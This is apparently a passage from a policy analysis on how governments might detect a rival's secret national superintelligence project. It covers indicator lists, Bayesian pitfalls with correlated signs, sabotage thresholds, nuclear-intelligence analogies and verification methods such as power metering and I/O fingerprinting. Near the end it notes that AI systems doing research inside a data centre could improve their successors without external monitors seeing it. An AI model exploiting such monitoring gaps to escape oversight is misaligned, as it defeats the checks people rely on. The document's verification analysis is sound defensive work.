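and the picture tells an observer nothing either way. The same reasoning would work for any large, guarded site in the world. A Chinese analyst could argue that the Genesis Mission is top cover for a superintelligence project beneath an American weapons laboratory, and that the lack of evidence shows how good the cover is.

The hypothesis becomes useful once it predicts something. Suppose the hidden centre had 500,000 H100-equivalents, like the secret project in *AI 2040*. With chips as inefficient as those at Huawei's Horinger site, it would need about 1 GW. An underground building can hide computers, but it still has to get rid of the heat. If the operators evaporated water to do so, each kilogram would carry away about 2.4 megajoules, so they would need

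1,000 megajoules per second ÷ 2.4 megajoules per kilogram ≈ 420 kilograms per second,

or about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. If they used the lake instead, it would warm up, and satellites can measure that. The site would also need heavy power lines, and roughly a quarter of China's AI chips would have to have gone missing from everywhere else.

An analyst who checked for all of these and found none should conclude that a data centre of that size is probably not there. A smaller facility could be better hidden, but it would also be less dangerous. If analysts explain away every failed search, their suspicion can't serve as an indicator and would be a terrible basis for sabotage.

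### CSET's 2022 watchboard

A more systematic way to look for hidden or neglected work is to decide in advance what to search for. Hannas and colleagues tried this with a prototype "watchboard", a list of warning signs of the kind intelligence agencies keep on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find out, from public information alone, who in China was taking what steps towards general AI.

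They started with about 30 organisations and a description of the research at each, drawn mostly from Chinese websites. They then added speakers at AGI conferences, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors of relevant articles in Chinese journals. The resulting database of people and organisations could show, for example, who wrote papers with whom.

The watchboard consisted of three lists: general signs of progress, research areas that might cause trouble, and keywords in Chinese and English. The keyword list was meant to hold between 100 and 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists. Software would regularly search the project's database, a large collection of scientific papers, the internet, and news services for these keywords. A match would alert a human analyst, who would decide whether it mattered.

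Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, where an early AGI programme had ended in 2011. An international survey had since dropped the university from its list. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute, 93 papers written jointly with researchers at Tencent, and professors who wrote openly about AGI, which showed that the system could detect renewed interest. But the researchers admit that they did not find an active AGI programme there, and call the difference between interest and a programme "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference matters for an indicator because many universities discuss AGI without trying to build it.

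The failure was Wuhan, and it is more instructive because the researchers already had some of the evidence. One of the city's universities had ranked first or second in China for AI papers in both 2015 and 2020. A national science fund had also given one Wuhan scientist $10.2 million to map the brain, almost 90 times the average grant in the same group of projects. The researchers left that grant out of their totals as an outlier, though an unusually large grant is the kind of observation to investigate first when looking for a crash programme. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in May 2021, and noticed the city only when state researchers and Huawei announced a general AI platform there.

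The approach has other limits. Its lists contain no numerical thresholds because there was no agreed way to measure progress towards general AI. A keyword search would miss a secret project, which would not publish or use the expected words. A list of known organisations also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that most surprised Western observers, was founded in 2023, a year after the study came out.

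Money and access may be the hardest problems. In a later summary of CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, the researchers call that follow-up study a "one-shot" effort for which they are seeking a lasting sponsor. They also warn that trust-based AI agreements depend on open access to scientific literature. In 2023 China's main academic database, one of the watchboard's sources, restricted some foreign institutions' access. A drop in visible Chinese papers on AGI could now mean that scientists had stopped publishing, as in 1942, or only that a subscription had lapsed.

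### The signs side by side

In the table, "absent" means that there is no public evidence of the sign. An "absent" entry is stronger evidence that the sign is really missing for the United States than for China, because US companies and agencies publish more.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with about a million H100-equivalents | Present, but companies own them | Absent |
| Most AI computing under one organisation | Absent | Ambiguous: the state coordinates data centres that several companies own |
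| A large share of computing used for research | Present at companies | Ambiguous: no comparable figures |
| AI doing much of the work of AI research | Ambiguous: partly, by companies' own measures | Ambiguous: no comparable figures |
| Public money for frontier models | Absent: Genesis mainly funds science | Ambiguous: state investors and bank support, thinly spread |
| State shares in a frontier developer | Absent from the 2025–26 measures | Present at Zhipu |
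| Officials able to order or halt training | Absent | Ambiguous: strong informal influence, no known orders |
| Officials able to block a release | Absent | Present |
| Official access to unreleased models | Present, but voluntary and temporary | Ambiguous: approval comes before public release |
| Limits on researchers' travel | Absent | Present in 2025 reports |
| Secrecy about AI work | Present: classified cyber tests and unpublished company methods | Ambiguous: much open publication, little view of military work |
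| A state institute devoted to AGI | Absent | Present: BIGAI, without frontier-scale computing |
| Official statements that the aim is superintelligence | Ambiguous since the September 2026 renaming | Absent: official documents mention only "general" AI |

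## How often would a combination of signs mislead?

Counting how many of these signs a country shows can mislead, because several may have the same cause. In the United States, the sites with a million H100-equivalents, the large share of computing that goes to research and the companies' secrecy about their methods all follow from commercial competition. An analyst who sees one of these signs should expect the other two, so finding them adds little evidence of a national project.

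### Three signs, or one sign seen three times

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Before looking at any evidence, an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has a national superintelligence project. Each of three signs appears in 80% of countries that have such a project and in 20% of those that don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

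odds after seeing a sign = odds before × P(sign | project) ÷ P(sign | no project)

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and each sign multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If the signs are independent, with no shared cause that makes them appear together, the three multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%. If all three reflect one commercial build-out, they always appear together and count as one sign, so the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

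The signs don't have to match perfectly for this to happen. Suppose one in five ordinary countries is having an AI boom, and each sign appears in 80% of those countries and 5% of the others. Each sign still appears in 20% of ordinary countries. But all three now appear together in about 10% of them, compared with 0.8% if the signs were independent, and seeing all three raises the probability of a project to only 21%. An observer who already knows about the boom learns nothing from the signs about whether there is a project, because a boom without a project produces them as often as a project does.

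Even if the signs are independent, the 77% depends heavily on guesses. If each sign actually appears in 40% of ordinary countries, the result falls to 30%. Nobody knows the true rate, and only a handful of countries have a frontier AI industry in which to measure it. The result also depends on the starting probability. An observer who started at 1% would end at 39%, and one who started at 20% would end at 94%, so two governments could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether a project exists. Published forecasts such as the workshop's 34% can't simply replace the 5%, because they estimate the chance of a future American project rather than the chance that a project already exists.

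An intelligence service might prefer a simple rule, such as raising the alarm when it sees at least two of the three signs. With independent signs and the same invented numbers, the possible rules perform as follows:

| Signs required | Real projects detected | Ordinary cases flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.8% | 23% |
| At least two | 90% | 10% | 69% |
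| At least one | 99% | 49% | 90% |

If the signs always appear together, the three rules are identical. Each detects 80% of real projects, and 83% of its alarms are false.

### How sure should a government be before it acts?

Whether 17% or 77% is enough to act on depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a missed detection, and *p* the probability that the project exists. Responding costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and doing nothing costs *pM*. A government should therefore respond when

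*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls quickly as the missed detection gets worse. The last column applies each threshold to the case in which all three signs have one cause:

| Cost of a missed detection, compared with a false alarm | Respond above | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Waits, even after seeing all three signs (17%) |
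| 9 times as high | 10% | Responds if it sees the signs (17%) |
| 24 times as high | 4% | Responds before looking for any signs (5%) |
| 99 times as high | 1% | Responds even after looking and finding none (1.3%) |

A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would mean total defeat is near the bottom of the table. It isn't irrational given that belief, but most of its responses would be aimed at ordinary AI development (83% in the second row).

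American officials behaved somewhat like this during the Second World War. The *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* describes how senior officials, including General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, repeatedly played down information suggesting that Germany had no significant bomb programme. If a German bomb could decide the war, even a small chance of one was a reason to carry on with the project. The Americans responded by building their own bomb. A government that responded to a small chance of superintelligence by attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be taking a different kind of risk.

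The simple rule assumes that responding always works, and costs nothing if the project is real. Sabotage meets neither condition. If it prevents the loss with probability *s*, and brings retaliation that costs *R* even when the target is real, the threshold becomes

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *sM* − *R*),

as long as *sM* is larger than *R*; otherwise the government should never attack. Take the last row of the table and suppose that retaliation costs as much as a false alarm. If sabotage works half the time, the threshold rises only from 1% to 2%. If it works one time in twenty, the threshold is about 20%. A government that doubts its own saboteurs should therefore demand much better evidence. Conversely, better sabotage makes it rational to attack on weaker suspicion, which is an awkward result for anyone who hopes that improving those abilities will keep the peace.

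### Arnold's observability problem

In an August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case without the arithmetic. A state that suspects a rival is close to superintelligence can wait for more information or attack. If it regards a missed project as an existential loss, attacking may look less harmful. Its rival can work this out too, and each side may then want to strike first because it expects the other to. Under the rule, the state must now also count the risk of being attacked while it waits. Once the expected harm from that risk is as large as the harm from a false alarm, the threshold is zero, so the decision no longer depends on the evidence.

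Arnold gives four reasons why states would have to make this choice with poor information:

- Computing power, chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, may be poor proxies for progress.
- Progress may come in bursts that are too quick for spies and inspectors.
- Development is spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying on a rival's AI can itself cause a crisis.

In the example of a bad proxy, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a bid for superintelligence. American spies could also miss a powerful new model architecture that needed no unusual hardware. Arnold would therefore track algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, along with talent and energy. However, a data centre's electricity use depends largely on its chips, so measuring both mostly checks the same fact twice. Evidence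 about algorithms would be more independent, but it is also the hardest to get.

Fast progress makes the problem of shared causes worse. To tell a boom from a project, a government has to wait for a sign that the boom would not produce, and it may not wait if it expects to have only weeks.

Dispersed development makes projects easier to miss, and it also makes false alarms more likely because there are more laboratories to check. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. Suppose a rival checks twelve ordinary laboratories for the three signs in the example, and the laboratories are independent of one another. If the signs are also independent of one another, the chance that at least one laboratory shows all three is about 9%. If the signs always occur together, the chance is 93%.

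Spying could give a state better information about a rival's progress, but an agent who can report that progress can also steal the rival's methods. Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring and theft, and warns that such theft could raise tensions. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but failed spy missions still almost led to dangerous escalation. States therefore have to weigh the value of extra information against the chance that collecting it starts a conflict.

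Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but deny that it counts against MAIM in particular. They say any race to superintelligence would involve poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs, and agree that these could push states into early or mistaken escalation. A country with a weak AI industry might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. In their view, MAIM is at least an attempt to manage the danger through verification, talks and graduated responses.

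They are right that the danger comes from states' fear of total defeat, which would lower their thresholds for acting whether or not anyone had published a theory of sabotage. But this doesn't show that MAIM helps on balance. Its inspections would improve the evidence if they came into being, but MAIM would also encourage states to prepare attacks and think of them as legitimate. If the preparations came first, as seems likely, states could for a time be readier to act on evidence that was no better than before.

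Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a test that works badly under the rule. They write that if a rival hardens its AI development against attack and refuses transparency despite earlier, smaller acts of sabotage, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a government whose ordinary data centres had just been sabotaged would very likely protect them too, so the sabotage would produce the sign that is supposed to justify more sabotage.

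### How nuclear inspectors rank their evidence

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps an internal encyclopedia called the Physical Model. It covers each step by which a state could obtain weapons material and lists the indicators of each process. The indicators include equipment with both nuclear and other uses, research and training, and traces in the environment (Boyer, Disser and colleagues, *The IAEA's Physical Model*, 2018). Agency staff and consultants rate each indicator strong, medium or weak.

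The rating measures how specific an indicator is to one process. A strong indicator rarely appears for any other reason, so P(sign | no project) is small. The ratio in Bayes' rule also includes P(sign | project), which depends on how necessary the indicator is. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) proposes rating that too. In the paper's example, centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, can be made with either a special steel or carbon fibre, so an inspector who fails to find one of these materials learns little. The paper adds that some materials fit too many processes to identify any one of them but would always interest an inspector.

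*Synthesis and evaluation analysis of the indicator information in nuclear safeguards applications* (Ruan, Liu and Carchon, 2002) proposes a way to combine such indicators step by step into an overall evaluation of a state, using verbal ratings. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but anyone who combines indicators still has to check which ones share a cause. One shipment of equipment can produce a customs record, a satellite picture and an informant's report, which might look like three independent pieces of medium-strength evidence.

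A similar list for AI would contain few strong indicators. A government order to begin a training run would probably qualify, but a huge data centre or a laboratory that stops publishing would not. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage because enriching uranium takes some equipment that few other industries want, whereas a superintelligence project and a chatbot company buy the same chips.

### Iraq, missed and then misread

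The Physical Model was part of the reforms that followed a failure in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no diversion of the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on enrichment, partly near those sites. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts expected to see it again. The American target list included two nuclear sites when the war began, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

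The mistake was to assume that any serious enrichment programme would show the expected signs. Iraq chose an old-fashioned method that made those signs less likely, so their absence was much weaker evidence than it seemed. An observer who expects every superintelligence project to need a million chips could make the same mistake about one that relied on a new algorithm.

Eleven years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. They learned that Iraq was trying to import high-strength aluminium tubes, and most wrongly concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges rather than conventional rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted the centrifuge explanation at the time, partly because the tubes closely matched those in a rocket that Iraq already made.

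Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, suggests that the analysts made the error more likely by concentrating on the chances of one hypothesis instead of comparing several. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Iraq would have sought such tubes 80% of the time if it was building centrifuges and 60% of the time if it wanted only rockets. An analyst who started with a 30% estimate that Iraq was building centrifuges should then have moved to just 36% after seeing the tubes. An analyst who asked only whether the tubes suited a centrifuge could easily have ended much higher.

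The analysts also had reasons to fear missing a weapons programme more than raising a false alarm. They had missed the first programme, and the attacks of September 2001 made another surprise seem intolerable. Alexander Bollfrass writes in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* that Iraq had also misled inspectors in the past, and that before 2003 it obscured the state of its weapons programmes to deter Iran.

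The bias towards seeing a threat appears to be widespread. Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made about 63,000 judgements of how likely various statements were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. In another test, half of the respondents judged a claim and the other half judged its opposite. The two averages should have added to 100% but came to 110%, so people tended to overestimate the chance of whichever version they saw. Officials asked how likely a project is to be a superintelligence project would therefore probably give a higher figure than if they were asked how likely it is to be ordinary commercial development and their answer were subtracted from 100%.

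These were quick survey answers rather than finished intelligence reports, and no Chinese officials took part. A two-minute warning about overconfidence reduced the bias, improving the average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would still have scored better, at 0.250.

### Counting past mistakes

Researchers who have counted nuclear misjudgements disagree about which kind is more common. Nicholas Miller examined 199 testable American estimates, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The figures in Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* work out as follows:

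| Period | Predicted pursuit of weapons | Of which wrong (false alarms) | Predicted restraint | Of which wrong (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 51 | 8 | 105 | 13 |
| **Total** | **83** | **26** | **116** | **17** |

Overall, 78% of the estimates were right, but in the first two years more than half of the predictions that a country would seek weapons were false alarms, many of them about friendly countries such as Canada, Sweden and Japan. Even among the 14 predictions from those years that Miller coded as certain, only 6 came true, compared with 29 out of 31 from 1960 onwards.

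Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and finds little support for other explanations. New spy satellites, for example, mostly did not cover the countries for which estimates improved. Nuclear analysts could see which countries had tested a bomb and which hadn't, but nobody has yet been able to check a prediction about a national superintelligence project against a known case. AI analysts are therefore closer to the position of nuclear analysts in 1957 than in 1966.

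Koch's *Weapons grade* describes an earlier count that looks worse for American intelligence. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo studied 16 countries suspected of seeking the bomb, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine. He suspects that existing policy often distorted the analysis. Warnings about North Korea, for instance, became more ominous in the early 2000s as its relations with Washington worsened. The same could happen with AI if a government that had already decided to treat China as a rival in a race asked its analysts whether China was racing.

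Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2018 article for Good Authority. The article reported that British and American estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

The studies partly disagree because they count different things. Miller scored predictions about intentions. Montgomery-Amo's figure covers whole countries, so a single serious overestimate can matter more than many sound reports. A list of countries already under suspicion leaves out any programme that nobody suspected. None of these totals gives an error rate that applies directly to AI.

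The patterns within the counts may be more useful. Bollfrass found that analysts were more often wrong about large, complex nuclear programmes and about those that also produced civilian energy. AI development is also large, complex and mostly civilian, so it may be similarly hard to judge. However, stricter IAEA inspections were associated with better intelligence, even where inspectors saw only declared sites.

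Bollfrass's closer study of how American, British and West German agencies assessed India and Argentina found that expectations of an arms race contributed to some overestimates of India. Since almost everyone describes American and Chinese AI as a race, each side should probably expect its own analysts to lean towards overestimating the other. The study also found that more raw intelligence about a government's intentions did not reliably make those intentions clearer. Before India's first nuclear test in 1974, American analysts gave little attention to the few reports that pointed to its plans, and each group of collectors assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence.

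Argentina shows that even a strong indicator can mislead. It secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which most observers would see as proof of a bomb programme, but Bollfrass concludes that the country probably never intended to make nuclear weapons. American analysts missed the plant and still judged Argentina's motives fairly well. If they had found it earlier, their estimate might have been worse.

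### When the observed state knows the list

The calculations so far assume that the observed state behaves as it would if nobody were watching. A state that knows which signs its rival is counting can suppress some and imitate others. Suppressing a sign makes it less informative by lowering P(sign | project), and imitating it does the same by raising P(sign | no project).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state with a real project suppresses two of the three independent signs, so that they appear no more often than in an ordinary country. A rule that requires all three would then detect about 3% of real projects, down from 51%. An observer who saw only the third sign and didn't know about the suppression would wrongly treat the two missing signs as evidence against a project. They would calculate a 1.3% probability that the project exists, when the correct figure is 17%.

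Imitation can be just as damaging. If ordinary countries showed each sign 60% of the time, seeing all three would raise the probability of a superintelligence project from 5% to only 11%. A government might encourage these signs to look stronger than it is, as Iraq tried to do towards Iran. The signs can also appear without any plan to deceive, for example when companies talk about superintelligence to attract investors.

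Arnold expects states under threat of sabotage to understate their progress. That would be rational for each of them, but a rival that found out would have reason to discount every later reassurance, including true ones. An innocent government would then find it harder to clear its name.

Observers have some protection because some signs are harder to fake than others. A government can easily change the wording of a speech, but it can't give up most of its computing power without slowing the project. A good list would therefore rate indicators by how hard they are to suppress or imitate, as well as by how specific and how necessary they are.

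The limits that a state refuses to accept can also be revealing. According to Bollfrass, intelligence analysts used such refusals as clues to which nuclear options a government wanted to keep open. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a useful warning, but Argentina also refused, largely out of national pride. A refusal is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely.

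Intelligence agencies usually respond to this problem by keeping their indicators secret. In the *Statement for the Record* (2000), the American intelligence officer for strategic and nuclear programmes told a Senate subcommittee that public answers would leave out anything important to countries hiding weapons work, which "do not need any more help". A government that relies on deterrence can partly do the same, by announcing which activity it will not tolerate but concealing how it would detect it. Parties to a treaty can conceal less, because they must agree in advance on what inspectors may measure, so each knows what the other will see.

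## Can the signs be measured without revealing secrets?

When negotiators agree on what inspectors may measure, they reveal part of their list of signs. The measuring itself can expose much more. Three kinds of secret are at risk.

Developers have the most to lose if their secrets leak. These secrets include a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the algorithms behind the model and any work for the armed forces. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium.

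Observers need to protect their sources and methods. Suppose American spies learn of a hidden Chinese data centre. If Washington publishes the proof, Beijing may work out who supplied it, and the next hidden site will be harder to find. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this kind of problem a "disclosure dilemma". The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) leaves open the related question of when revealing a clandestine capability steadies relations between states and when it is better to keep quiet.

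The third secret is the list of signs, which loses value once the observed state knows it. Tests of ability have the same weakness, since a developer can train a model on published questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests publishing some verification methods so that everyone can look for flaws, and keeping others confidential. Random sampling reduces the need for secrecy, because both sides can know exactly how a check works as long as the inspected side can't predict which chips or records the inspectors will pick.

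### Enough inspection, but not too much

A government could remove nearly all doubt by letting its rival look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments rarely do. Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that could respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal would save both of them money, but it has to survive the first state's temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount for later payoffs, that state keeps its word when

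[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheater stands to lose. *G* is the advantage the new weapon would bring, and *k* is the cost of trying to get the weapon.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an effort in each period. If it is worth 80, the required chance rises to two in three.

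Openness also has an upper limit. Inspectors who visit a military base learn how to attack it, and beyond some point their government would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If that point comes when inspections have a 50% chance of detecting cheating, the two states can make a deal over the weapon worth 50 but not over the one worth 80. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They also prove that if inspection leaked nothing of military value, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

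The historical cases fit the theory. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow the regime. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships in that period, which spies could count without permission. These cases show that the trade-off matters, but not how often it is the deciding obstacle.

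In the model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Leaving out false accusations matters for AI because most signs of a national superintelligence project also appear in ordinary AI development. Inspectors would therefore have to see enough to clear innocent states as well as to catch guilty ones.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which might require inspecting many military bases. Counting AI chips is more like checking the first ban, while finding out what the chips are computing is more like checking the second. One cluster can be used to serve a bank, train next year's model and plan military logistics in the same week, so a full record of its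 work would expose all three. Commercial and military work can be closely linked, as in 2025, when the US Defense Department awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. AI is therefore a hard case because the potential advantage from superintelligence calls for close inspection, which is dangerous when the same chips are used for other secret work.

Better instruments may make an agreement harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring.

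As a partial remedy, Katzke and Futerman propose separating the clusters that train frontier models from the computers that run military AI. They think this would take fairly little effort, and they expect states to accept some leakage anyway because avoiding a race is worth so much to them. Separation would protect military secrets but not weights and algorithms, which are in the training cluster. It would also create military data centres that inspectors never enter, where a government could hide a training run.

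A treaty could limit that danger by capping the electricity supply to each military site, which inspectors could meter from the fence. At the Abilene site's ratio of computing to power, a 5 MW site would hold about 6,000 H100-equivalents and need more than six years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit Aguirre proposed. However, the armed forces might well want more than 5 MW, and they could connect several sites.

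### The warhead and the green light

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of letting an inspector confirm that a container holds a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. Their solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes a revealing measurement and displays only whether the container passed.

A detector records the gamma rays and neutrons coming from the container. Electronics inside the device check a few agreed properties, for instance that plutonium is present, that its mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, and that its mass exceeds a set threshold. A green or red light shows the result. The full measurement, from which an expert could infer details of the design, never leaves the device. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such systems between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype, but no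 treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

Both sides also have to trust the measuring device. The owner fears that it hides a transmitter, and the inspector fears that it is rigged to show a green light whatever it measures. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

An AI version might work as follows. A treaty limits training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer brings its records into a shielded room, where an agreed program works out the size of the run with the usual approximation:

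FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the answer is 9 × 10²⁵, so the light turns green. The inspectors learn that the run was legal, but not how large the model is or how much text it was trained on.

But whoever asks the question must not be free to change it. If they could choose a new limit each time, they could keep asking whether the run was above or below the middle of the remaining range, and ten answers would narrow the range about a thousandfold. The parties therefore have to fix the test in advance, which again means revealing part of the list of signs.

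The comparison breaks down over the evidence. Plutonium emits radiation whatever its owner writes in the paperwork, but the program in the shielded room reads records that the developer has supplied. Someone still has to show that the records describe what the chips really did. And neither kind of barrier can rule out another warhead, or another data centre, somewhere else. Baker and colleagues accordingly divide verification into four tasks:

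- confirming that the declared work took place as described;
- confirming that it was allowed;
- ruling out undeclared work in known data centres;
- ruling out hidden data centres.

A cheater would exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors do worst, so doing three very well helps little if they do the fourth poorly.

### Counting chips and metering power

Disclosing where chips are located reveals relatively little. Baker and colleagues regard the ownership of data centres as less sensitive than their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets, which is a concern if the other side has threatened sabotage. But satellites can already find the largest sites, so the list would mostly add smaller ones.

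Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, using serial numbers, visits and cameras. If a fraction *p* of the chips on a register is missing, checking *n* of them finds at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is gone. This requires permission to visit but no new technology, and it works much better for new chips than for those already smuggled. To find smuggled chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which outlines MIRI's draft treaty, proposes combining supply records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers, spying and inspections of suspicious sites. The paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's drawbacks.

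Pruet and colleagues suggest two national measures beyond a chip count. "National Inference Compute" would measure how fast a country can produce model output of a given quality, and outsiders could estimate it roughly from the country's chips. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure the time from a government's decision to use the country's computing for a national purpose until that capacity is ready. The second measure would be very useful here because it would show how quickly ordinary AI development could become a national project. But an accurate figure would depend on mobilisation plans, which governments normally keep from their rivals.

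Power meters can show something about what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a meter outside the chips and an algorithm that searches a noisy signal for the regular rhythm of training. The method can detect training that an operator has hidden inside a declared service for customers. Of the many attempts at concealment, only varying the amount of real work in each step weakened the detector. Over a long run, the method caught most of the disguised cases within a day.

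That is a considerable improvement on earlier experiments, in which nobody was trying to hide anything. Whether a day is fast enough depends on the limit being enforced. If the whole Abilene site were training in secret, it would complete about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day, well below Aguirre's limit but 70 times the MIRI draft's. The method is also designed to detect training in which all the chips work in step, but much of reinforcement learning and automated AI research looks more like serving customers. A meter would therefore be better at detecting a secret pretraining run than secret research done by AI systems.

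Other work measures individual chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including some with training hidden among declared customer requests. Baker and colleagues would compare the total work implied by a site's meters with the work its owner has declared. Undeclared work should either make the declared jobs run suspiciously slowly or make the site use more power than those jobs need. The errors would be small only with about one sensor per chip, which means making and installing millions of sensors. One per server rack would be much cheaper but would make undeclared work easier to hide.

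A power meter reveals less than a copy of the data would, but a detailed power record still shows how busy a cluster is and how long each training step takes. A competitor might use that to estimate a model's size or the efficiency of its code. The owner would also worry that the sensor secretly did more than measure power. Baker and colleagues propose simple published designs, random tear-downs and no internet connection.

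### Recording the work and re-running samples

To check what a cluster computed, inspectors need records that the operator can't rewrite later. Cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files, provide them. Any change to a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so a developer can hand over the hashes immediately and keep the contents private.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply this to everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

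1. Taps on every cable to the outside world capture the traffic.
2. A gateway device evens out the timing of messages and overwrites the fields in which an operator could hide information.
3. The device sends hashes of the traffic to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the original data.
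5. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and tells the inspectors only whether the results agree.

If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of the false records, by the same formula as for missing chips. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

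The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, which matters because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a security chip made by the other. So far it exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave it to others to provide the secure facility and guard the building.

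The taps are meant to stop an operator from secretly taking results out of a data centre, and don't directly prevent secret work inside it. This limitation matters a great deal for superintelligence, because a group of AIs doing research could improve their own successor for months without sending anything out. Pruet and colleagues similarly warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but the most thorough versions require redesigned networking hardware, and either unencrypted traffic or access to the keys.

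Inspectors can also check training by repeating parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model along with the data and code, and gives the inspectors their hashes. The inspectors choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat it on separate computers and check whether the result roughly matches the next snapshot. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model. AFTUNE first checks the stored records against their hashes, then repeats selected layers and steps inside secure hardware, so the customer doesn't have to repeat the whole job.

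A state would be a tougher opponent than a cloud provider trying to save money. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined cheat might forge plausible snapshots of training that never took place, and in 2025 they listed better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved problem. An honest record of one training run also doesn't reveal a second run on other chips, so re-running has to be combined with metering.

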